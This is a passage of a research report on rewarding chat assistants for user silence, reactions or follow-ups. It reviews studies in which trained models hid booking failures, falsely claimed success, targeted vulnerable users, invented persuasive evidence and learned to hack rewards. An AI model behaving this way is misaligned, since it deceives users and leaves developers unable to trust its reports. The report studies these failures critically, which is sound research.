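These comparisons take the models as they are, and training on a score can also change how often a model abstains. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained small language models with two rewards based on known answers. A binary reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. A three-way reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The following averages are for Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's small models, on four sets of questions without access to documents:

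| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so it was right slightly more often and wrong much more often. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half and lowered the share of right answers by about one percentage point.

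The training method explains the difference. Wei and colleagues used GRPO, which reinforces whichever answers to a question score above the average. The binary reward gives both an abstention and a made-up fact −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher. A silence reward with an fW of 0.3 and an fA of 0.7 would give the made-up fact 0.70 on average and the abstention 0.30, so it should suppress abstention at least as strongly as the binary reward did. This is an inference from the scores, since the experiment didn't include training a model on silence.

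*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that changing the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. In the silence model, that reward is 1 − fA. If users became less patient with "I don't know", the assistant would learn to guess more, even if nobody at the company had decided that it should.

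### Two ways to earn more

The silence reward does increase with accuracy. In the example of the confident answer, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the expected reward from 0.82 to 0.84. In general, a gain in accuracy raises the expected reward by that gain multiplied by fW − fC, the difference between how often users react to wrong answers and how often they react to right ones. The reward is a reasonable substitute for checking the answers when this difference is large, but accuracy has no effect on it when the difference is zero.

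The assistant can also earn more by making its wrong answers less likely to be questioned. Lowering fW from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.04 to the reward, twice as much as improving accuracy from 60% to 70%. It also reduces the reward for improving accuracy, since the same improvement would add only 0.01 with fW at 0.2.

An assistant might lower fW in two ways. Suppose that 60% of users notice a wrong answer and half of those write back, which gives an fW of 0.3. A smoother explanation could reduce the number who notice. A cheerful "Have a great trip!" at the end could leave that number unchanged but lead fewer of them to write, because the conversation feels over. Wang and colleagues propose a correction for quiet users, but it could help only with people who notice an error and don't write.

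Some of the pressure to prevent follow-ups is useful. If the assistant explains how to claim a refund before the traveller has to ask, fC falls and she saves time. Lowering fC from 0.1 to 0 would add 0.06 to the reward, more than either of the other changes. A developer who looks only at the rising reward can't tell whether the answers have become more complete, more accurate or more persuasive.

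Hiding errors adds less reward as assistants improve, because there are fewer errors to hide. Cutting fW by a given amount raises the reward by that amount multiplied by 1 − *p*. With fW at 0.3 and fC at 0.1, a small gain in accuracy raises the reward more than an equally small cut in fW once *p* exceeds 0.8. This is reassuring for everyday questions, which current assistants mostly answer correctly, but less so for questions at the edge of their knowledge. Even above 0.8, the comparison ignores effort. Getting more facts right may require better data or access to the airline's records, whereas a change of tone requires neither and applies to every answer at once.

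*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model trained on an imperfect reward with one rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers concluded that the imperfect reward taught the model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. On the question-answering task, the model rewarded only for correctness generally gave unconvincing explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. If unsure users ask more questions, a reward for silence would penalise that model for its explanations even when its answers were right.

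### Judging from part of the picture

The traveller reads the assistant's answer but not her fare conditions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and the developer trains the system on their preferences. In their model, a person observes only part of what happened, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the attempt that seems better under that belief. Standard training assumes that the person saw everything.

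The researchers distinguish between *J*, the average value of what a system does, and *J*obs, the average value it appears to have to the person judging it. They show that if a given course of events always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited data picks the system with the highest *J*obs. They also define an overestimation error, *E*⁺, which is how much better events look than they are, and an underestimation error, *E*⁻, which is how much worse they look. Each is zero when the other applies, and both are averaged over everything the system does.

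Two undesirable behaviours follow from these definitions, each relative to some reference system:

- **Deceptive inflation:** *E*⁺ is higher and *J*obs is higher. The system looks better partly because people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** *E*⁻ is lower and *J* is lower. The system gives people a fuller picture of its good work, but at a cost that makes the overall result worse.

Their theorem covers cases where the system that looks best isn't truly the best, and the truly best system doesn't look best. The system that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. The proof needs only one identity:

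*J*obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

The system that looks best has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J* than the truly best one, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so the system that looks best must have a higher *E*⁺ or a lower *E*⁻.

In the fare question, suppose that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the hedged and confident answers are each right 60% of the time. Travellers, however, think the confident answer has a 90% chance of being right and the hedged one 60%. Switching from the hedged to the confident answer raises the average overestimation error from 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the apparent value from 0.6 to 0.9. The switch is therefore deceptive inflation under the formal definition, which doesn't require intent. Overjustification might be a page of fare rules that reassures the traveller but wastes her time.

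Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log shows nothing about a package, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Training teaches the agent to hide failures if the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, but not if she is suspicious enough. In simulations, the switch happened exactly where the theory predicted. An empty log is similar to a conversation without complaints, because the result depends on how the reader interprets the missing message. In the log example, though, the evaluator misreads only the silence, while in a chat the user misreads the answer and the developer then misreads the user's silence.

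#### From comparisons to silence

The theorem doesn't directly cover rewards for silence, because Lang and colleagues' evaluators deliberately compare two attempts, which silent users don't do. But the underlying problem still applies. If right and wrong answers look the same to users, fC and fW are equal, and the assistant can earn more reward only by changing how its answers look. The people who saw plain text in the SUV experiment described earlier came close to this case, because they followed up equally often after right and wrong answers.

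Lang and colleagues show that *J*obs equals *J* if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, but they call this exception unrealistic. A traveller who knew that the assistant answered 60% of fare questions correctly would discount its confident tone. Ordinary users rarely know such a figure, and it would change whenever the company released a new version.

The researchers also acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that people implicitly calculate expected values. More importantly for chat, they assume that the system's words don't directly determine what people observe, which excludes cases such as an AI asset manager that falsely tells its client that her investments are growing. An assistant that answers questions always violates this assumption, because its own text is most of what the user sees. That probably makes the problem worse than in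 the formal model.

Later work goes beyond hidden facts. *RLHS* (2025) argues that misalignment from human feedback arises more generally when people are significantly uncertain about what they see or what will happen next. The traveller faced both kinds of uncertainty, since she couldn't see her fare conditions or foresee what would happen at the counter. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a developer who ignores the difference between what people believe and what is true ends up with the return as people perceive it, which leads to the same two failures.

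Knowing what people believe doesn't always solve the problem. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues tested training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view, and it found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices fitted more than one account of what she wanted, so more feedback of the same kind couldn't have shown which was right.

### Assumptions that could reverse the result

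The advantage of confidence depends on the assumption that hedging invites more questions. Some users may instead challenge confident claims more often than hedged ones. Suppose they question 90% of confident errors and only 60% of hedged ones, with the other rates unchanged. At 60% accuracy, the two styles would earn the same reward, 0.58. Below that accuracy, hedging would earn more, and the reward would encourage caution on the questions where it is most needed. This could happen with experts, who can recognise a mistake and may be quick to object to an overconfident one.

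*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges lowered users' confidence in a model's answer and their willingness to act on it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on either. A reward for silence might therefore remove first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" but leave impersonal ones. The assistant would still appear to express doubt, but users would be no more careful.

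Some ways of showing uncertainty may even reduce questioning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions after seeing a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of made participants agree with it more often than showing no uncertainty did. Showing the uncertainty of each step in its reasoning didn't increase agreement, but participants checked other sources less. Neither format reliably made their final answers more accurate. Participants saw prepared answers and couldn't reply to the model, so the experiment didn't measure follow-up rates. But it suggests that a reward for silence could favour displays of uncertainty merely because they reassure people.

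Abstentions could also end conversations instead of prolonging them. If 95% of users gave up after "I don't know" and didn't write again, abstaining would earn 0.95, more than the 0.90 for a confident answer that is certain to be right, and the assistant would learn to refuse everything. A developer would soon notice, and could withhold the reward when a user leaves after an abstention, much as Intercom doesn't charge for a conversation in which Fin gives no answer. But an abstention would then always earn 0, so guessing would always have a higher expected reward as long as some users let errors pass.

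Right answers sometimes lead to more questions than wrong ones. A good explanation of fare classes may make the traveller curious about upgrades, and *WildReward* counts relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive feedback for this reason. If fC exceeds fW, the silence reward falls as accuracy rises, and the rule for guessing reverses. With fC at 0.4, fW at 0.3 and fA at 0.35, the assistant would earn the most reward by answering only when it was more likely to be wrong than right.

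The model also assumes that silence is the only reward. A developer who can detect errors could subtract a penalty for each one. With fW at 0.3 and fA at 0.7, a penalty above 0.4 would stop the assistant from guessing when it is certain to be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, as large as the reward for silence, and the developer has to catch every error that users miss.

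Finally, the result depends on how the developer assigns credit within a conversation. The model scores each answer separately, so a hedged answer that leads to a useful second question gets 0 even if the next answer solves the problem. Giving every answer the same reward as the last one would remove that penalty. But every conversation stops eventually, so unless the developer also distinguished good endings from bad ones, every answer would get 1 and the assistant would have nothing to learn from.

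## What did assistants learn when they were trained on replies, reactions and endings?

In 2023, two teams working on social chatbots rewarded messages that users replied to. Meta later trained a chatbot on heart reactions, which users often leave as they end a chat. Cursor trained a coding assistant on users' complaints and on how long they kept its code. None of these developers rewarded silence alone, and they seldom checked whether the answers had become more accurate. Two further experiments did check, but they used ratings from evaluators or simulated users.

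### Rewarding a reply

Pang and colleagues used the BlenderBot logs to compare several signals on one chatbot. For each signal, they used a classifier that predicted the signal to pick one of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. The researchers also used the language model GPT-3.5 to check the replies for various traits, and its labels matched their own more than 90% of the time.

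| What the classifier predicted | Comparisons won minus lost (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| The user replies | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| The user replies joyfully with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Choosing messages that were likely to get a reply made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and people liked it no better than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into responding one more time. The joy signal halved the share of controversial messages and produced replies that people preferred. Both signals depend on whether the user replies, but the joy signal also depends on what the reply says.

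The evidence that the joy signal helped is stronger than the evidence that the reply signal did harm. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that GPT-3.5 checked about 200 replies per version. If so, controversial replies rose from 34 to 49 with the reply signal and fell from 34 to 17 with the joy signal. A simple significance test gives *p* ≈ 0.06 for the rise and *p* ≈ 0.01 for the fall.

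The last column of the table is only weak evidence that rewarding silence discourages questions, even though asking a question is an obvious way to get a reply. When the researchers ignored users' behaviour and kept the candidate to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability, 43% of the replies sought information. Most of the increase from 32.5% to 47.5% may therefore come from choosing among 20 candidates.

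Nobody checked whether the replies were true. The closest measure was insincerity, which included deceit, and it hardly changed (20% originally, 21% with the reply signal and 22.5% with the joy signal). Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many messages or words the user would write in the rest of the conversation, but they couldn't train a useful classifier for either.

#### Continuing the chat or accepting the message

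Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Users who dislike a chatbot's message can press a button to get a different one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) compared a reward for continuing the conversation with a reward for not pressing that button. The second reward treats the lack of a complaint as approval, so it is closer to a reward for silence, although it is also given when users carry on talking without pressing the button.

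The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and a reward model picked one. Over 30 days, separate groups of new users tried three reward models and a version of the chatbot without one. The changes relative to that version were:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
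| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding the absence of a complaint barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as rewarding continuation did. The stated uncertainty is about 4.5 points either way, so the difference in retention is fairly clear, but the advantage of combining the two signals is less certain. Rewarding the absence of complaints can evidently improve a product when users can judge each message at once and object with a tap. Someone chatting with a fictional pirate knows immediately whether a reply is dull, but the traveller couldn't tell that the answer she got was wrong.

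Irvine and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and accuracy would mean little for most such characters. Some of the paper's minor results are still placeholders such as "X%", so it may not have had a thorough final check.

In one incidental result, conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second and 6% shorter when they delayed them by two. If people write less when they have to wait, that would also help explain why Fin's resolution rate rises with slower responses. Chai's reward would count the lost messages as a failure, while Intercom's rule would count some of them as resolutions, so the meaning of an ending depends heavily on the product.

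Rewarding longer conversations could also favour messages that are much more worrying than dull or provocative ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of heavy chatbot users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who already wanted a long conversation may have prompted the chatbot to send such messages. But a reward model trained on conversation length would learn from the same correlations, whatever their cause.

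### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's experiment is the clearest case of a chatbot learning to end conversations. Han and colleagues chose to train on heart reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week. When the researchers read the messages that had received hearts, they commonly found encouragement, factual answers that seemed correct, and warm closings to the conversation. Users often left a heart to sign off, so the label the researchers had chosen to reward satisfaction also marked endings.

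They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
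| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a question, such as how else they could help, about half as often as the version without the reward.

#### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get a heart as an average message. The farewell usually came at the end of a pleasant conversation, which was presumably what the user appreciated. The reward model learned only the correlation between farewells and hearts, so it gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot trained on those scores began saying goodbye.

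In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the chatbot. The version without the heart reward says hello and asks what it can do. In the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart, the chatbot says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user had typed something unclear. In another example, a user says their day is going badly. One reply ends with a question about what is on the user's mind, and the higher-scoring one ends by introducing a list of places to get support.

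The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% increase in hearts. Per million messages, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280, while messages containing "bye" rose from 7,200 to 28,000. If each extra goodbye was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the 20,800 extra goodbyes would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. The rest probably came from the cheerful tone the researchers noticed throughout, with more exclamation marks and expressions of warmth. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot said goodbye nearly four times as often for very few extra hearts because it was trained on the reward model's predictions, not on users' actual reactions to the new goodbyes.

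A reward for silence would directly target endings, which Meta's reward favoured by accident. It would probably favour farewells and fewer closing questions at least as strongly as Meta's did, since both give the user less reason to write. But Meta's result is about how conversations ended, and doesn't show that users left with wrong answers.

#### Hearts and correctness

Han and colleagues measured the helpfulness and safety of the three versions but not their accuracy. They found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, even though users had given hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Either the hearts in a million examples were too weak a signal of accuracy for the reward model to learn from, or users had often been wrong about which answers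 were accurate.

The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. That score comes from another reward model, trained on experts' preferences between answers, so it may partly reflect accuracy but doesn't measure it separately.

The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data helped only slightly. Yet the finished chatbots refused acceptable requests about as often as before and violated safety rules only slightly more often, probably because a separate safety reward offset the low scores for refusing.

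### Cursor's live training

Cursor's results show that training on user behaviour doesn't always make an assistant finish too early. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, a version of its continually retrained coding model, Jackson and colleagues reported the following changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

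The increase in lasting edits makes a real improvement more likely, since programmers usually remove code that doesn't work. The fall in complaints alone could mean only that more users gave up or missed a bug. Lasting edits are still an indirect measure of correctness, as a hidden bug can stay in the code for months. The shorter wait could also have put users in a better mood. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable such small changes are.

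Before releasing a new version, Cursor also tested it on sets of coding tasks to check that it hadn't become significantly worse. These tests could catch a version that pleased users but wrote worse code, a protection that a reward for silence alone would lack.

Neither of Composer's two forms of reward hacking, the broken commands and the needless clarifying questions, closed the conversation. Composer learned to ask more questions because a question put off a risky edit, whereas Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer. If Cursor had rewarded only the absence of a follow-up, Composer's questions would have lowered its reward, because a clarifying question invites an answer. A developer therefore has to work out which easy responses a particular reward favours. Intercom says its Apex models hallucinate less than the models they replaced, which is another reason not to assume that customer feedback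 must make an assistant less accurate.

#### Holding back a suggestion

Cursor has also trained a model to make fewer suggestions. Its Tab feature suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept or ignore each suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a version trained on live use made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them.

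The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, so the number they ignored would fall from 70 to 49. The model had learned to abstain when a suggestion was unlikely to be useful. Rewarding a chat assistant when the user doesn't follow up may discourage it from abstaining. The difference is that Cursor can see whether the programmer takes each suggestion.

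Even users' acceptance of suggestions can be a misleading signal. GitHub writes in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to count the characters that users accepted and kept, among other measures, and reports a 20% increase in them with a new model. GitHub describes the bias towards short suggestions as a possibility and gives no figure for its size.

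Another approach is to train on the content of users' replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) did this with four small models in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leaving out conversations with no follow-up. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by between −0.1 and +0.8 points.

### Approval from people who can't check

The traveller couldn't see her fare conditions. Two experiments from 2024 trained language models to win approval in similar circumstances, and both checked the models' claims against known facts.

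For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, researchers had 45 people judge a model's work from before and after it was trained. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgments.

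The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. In programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest official tests, which imitated the simple checks that people tend to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
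|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was largely undeserved. In the earlier follow-up model, fW is the share of wrong answers that users question. If people who accept an answer stay silent, the first row means that fW fell from 0.59 to 0.35.

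Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for instance by arguing for one choice and then the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, a program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier program had failed the first one. But the later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

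#### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had often been unable to answer correctly. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the software cut them off after a few hundred. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the story, so they had little to go on except how convincing the argument sounded.

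Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

This is a serious but incomplete objection to using the reading results as evidence about well-designed training. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people, so they can't say whether the arguments in their versions had become more persuasive. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun the training. The original researchers told them that limiting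 the information was intentional, because people who evaluate answers often don't have all of it.

The disputed set-up resembles a reward for silence quite closely. Neither the airline's assistant nor a reward model that predicts silence could see the traveller's fare conditions, so the assistant could learn to make its answers about her fare sound right, but not to make them correct. The rerun with full stories suggests giving both models the airline's records as a remedy. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid evaluators from users, and they accept that optimising for user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in released products. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 fits that description.

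#### Bookings that failed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations. The researchers then trained it to write more like the best-rated sixteenth of them and less like the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

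In one task, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking software always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned not to. Instead, it told users that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk them out of the trip, or asked for more details as if nothing had happened. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

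This experiment is the closest to the traveller's case, because in both the truth is disappointing and the user can't check it. A reward for silence would probably encourage the same behaviour. Someone who learns that her booking has failed is likely to write again, whereas someone who thinks she has a ticket has no reason to. The third tactic is an exception, since asking for more details keeps the conversation going.

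The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples to the training didn't help much in the settings they tested, even when these made up to three quarters of the data.

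Another test used simulated users with personal problems such as gambling and smoking. Only 2% of them rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their bad habits. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change. Average results can therefore look good while a small group of users gets harmful answers. The same could happen if only a few users silently accepted confident errors.

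Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, and with a different training method. But a language model played the users and rated the chatbot, and it may be easier to fool than a person who needs to be on a flight. Every booking in the experiment also failed, so the chatbot never faced the usual mix of successes and failures. The researchers add that users would probably discover a false booking eventually.

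### How each result bears on silence

| Work | What the training favoured | Was accuracy measured? | Bearing on a reward for silence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | A reply, or a joyful reply | No | The mere presence of a reply was a worse signal than its content | Rewards the opposite of silence |
| Irvine and colleagues | Continuing the chat, or no retry | No | Rewarding a missing complaint can bring users back | Users could judge each message at once |
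| Han and colleagues | A heart reaction | No | The chatbot learned to say goodbye and ask less | A heart is deliberate approval, unlike silence |
| Jackson and colleagues | Satisfied users and good edits | Only indirectly, through lasting edits | Complaints fell as more edits lasted, and one hack added questions | Mixed signals, with no margins of error |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Answers revised in light of the next message | Yes, with almost no loss | Learning from follow-ups need not reduce knowledge | Leaves out silent endings |
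| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* | Answers that seem right | Yes, with almost no change | People questioned fewer errors after training | Disputed set-up, and evaluators had to give a verdict |
| Chandna and colleagues | The same, with the full story available | Yes, it rose from 49% to 72% | Access to the facts may matter more than the kind of approval | One setting, with no human evaluators |
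| Williams and colleagues | High ratings from simulated users | Yes, for claims about bookings | The chatbot hid failures that users couldn't see | No real users, and ratings instead of silence |

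## Is the user's next message a better signal than its absence?

The next message is usually the better signal, because it can show that an answer failed and often what was wrong with it. But a user who misses an error, as the traveller did, has no reason to write back.

### Kinds of follow-up

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' messages into five categories. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After the researchers removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, of which 77 contained a total of 101 cases of feedback.

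| Category | Cases | What the traveller might write |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 | "I mean, do I get my money back if I cancel?" |
| Points out an error and corrects it | 18 | "No, my ticket says non-refundable" |
| Points out an error without correcting it | 13 | "That's wrong" |
| Asks for clarification | 24 | "Does that include the booking fee?" |
| Praises the answer | 9 | "Great, thank you!" |

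The scheme treats the first four categories as negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think praise is rare because correcting an assistant may get the user a better answer, while thanking it brings little practical benefit.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues took most of their categories from an earlier scheme, which also covered users who ignore an error and continue. They left this category out because it only makes sense if someone has already marked the error in the assistant's answer. From the user's messages alone, a person who missed a mistake looks the same as a satisfied person moving on to the next task.

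#### Interest or dissatisfaction?

A request for clarification is harder to interpret than a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count it as mildly negative because they take the answer to have been broadly right but incomplete. Kim, Choi and colleagues view requests for more information more favourably in *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024). They studied Cue, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. A language model sorted 2,061 follow-ups from real users by motive, and trained evaluators rated the answers that came before them.

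Users most often followed up to explore the topic further. Answers tended to have lower ratings when the user reworded the question or reacted to the answer itself. Rewording was associated with uninformative answers, and reactions with low ratings for trustworthiness, which evaluators judged by whether the answer was factually correct. Objections therefore carry some information about accuracy. The researchers took requests for additional information as a sign that users were broadly satisfied but wanted more.

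The language model sorted only 71% to 74% of test messages correctly. Kim and colleagues excluded answers that had failed completely. Every answer in the sample had a follow-up, so the study can't compare these answers with ones that got none.

Most follow-ups express no positive or negative feeling. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to a coding assistant over nine weeks. A language model rated the sentiment of each message after the first in a conversation. About 7% of all messages were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral, and the rest opened conversations. So roughly nine in ten follow-ups were neutral, and a reward for silence would penalise all of these.

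The text of developers' messages still gave their employer much more data than ratings did, since only 0.6% of messages came with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a sample that Nam and colleagues checked by hand, the model's label was right 75% of the time. The model had at first labeled pasted error messages as negative sentiment, so the researchers had it rate only what the developer had written. That improves the measure of sentiment but discards direct evidence that the code didn't work.

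### How much feedback is there, and can a model find it?

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in their 109 conversations. The number that contained feedback was:

| User's message | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

These shares are too high for conversations in general, because the LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. That excludes single-message conversations, which can't contain any.

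*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta-led paper, gives a broader count from WildChat. GPT-4o classified 27% of user messages as opening requests, 40% as new requests and 27% as renewed attempts with some feedback. Another 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1.25% were praise. After the fifth message, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83%. People tend to leave once they have what they need, so the users still writing at that point are largely still trying to get it.

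Finding the feedback automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini full conversations, its precision was 61% and its recall 36%. For every 100 messages with feedback, it would find 36 and wrongly flag another 23. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, which had a precision of 43% and a recall of 58% on their own sample. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But some of the difficulty comes from the messages themselves, since even two members of Liu's team reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

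#### Praise for the wrong things

The rare praise in these logs is also a doubtful reward. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than others. In examples they read, users praised the assistant for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers followed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded praise would be rewarding some of this compliance.

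Under 3% of answers were refusals, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Among users who wrote back, then, refusals don't seem to have drawn complaints more often than other answers did, though this comparison leaves out users who left without replying.

Praise may not add much even when it is sincere. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model, on about 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's in 78% of comparisons. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on ordinary conversations.

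#### Mixed results from training

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps. They took requests whose answers had drawn complaints, had GPT-4o-mini write new answers with or without the user's feedback, and trained two small models on the results. MTBench has 80 short questions in two parts, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests. GPT-4 graded both, so neither score directly measures accuracy. The results with WildChat data were:

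| Training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, ignoring the feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, using the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

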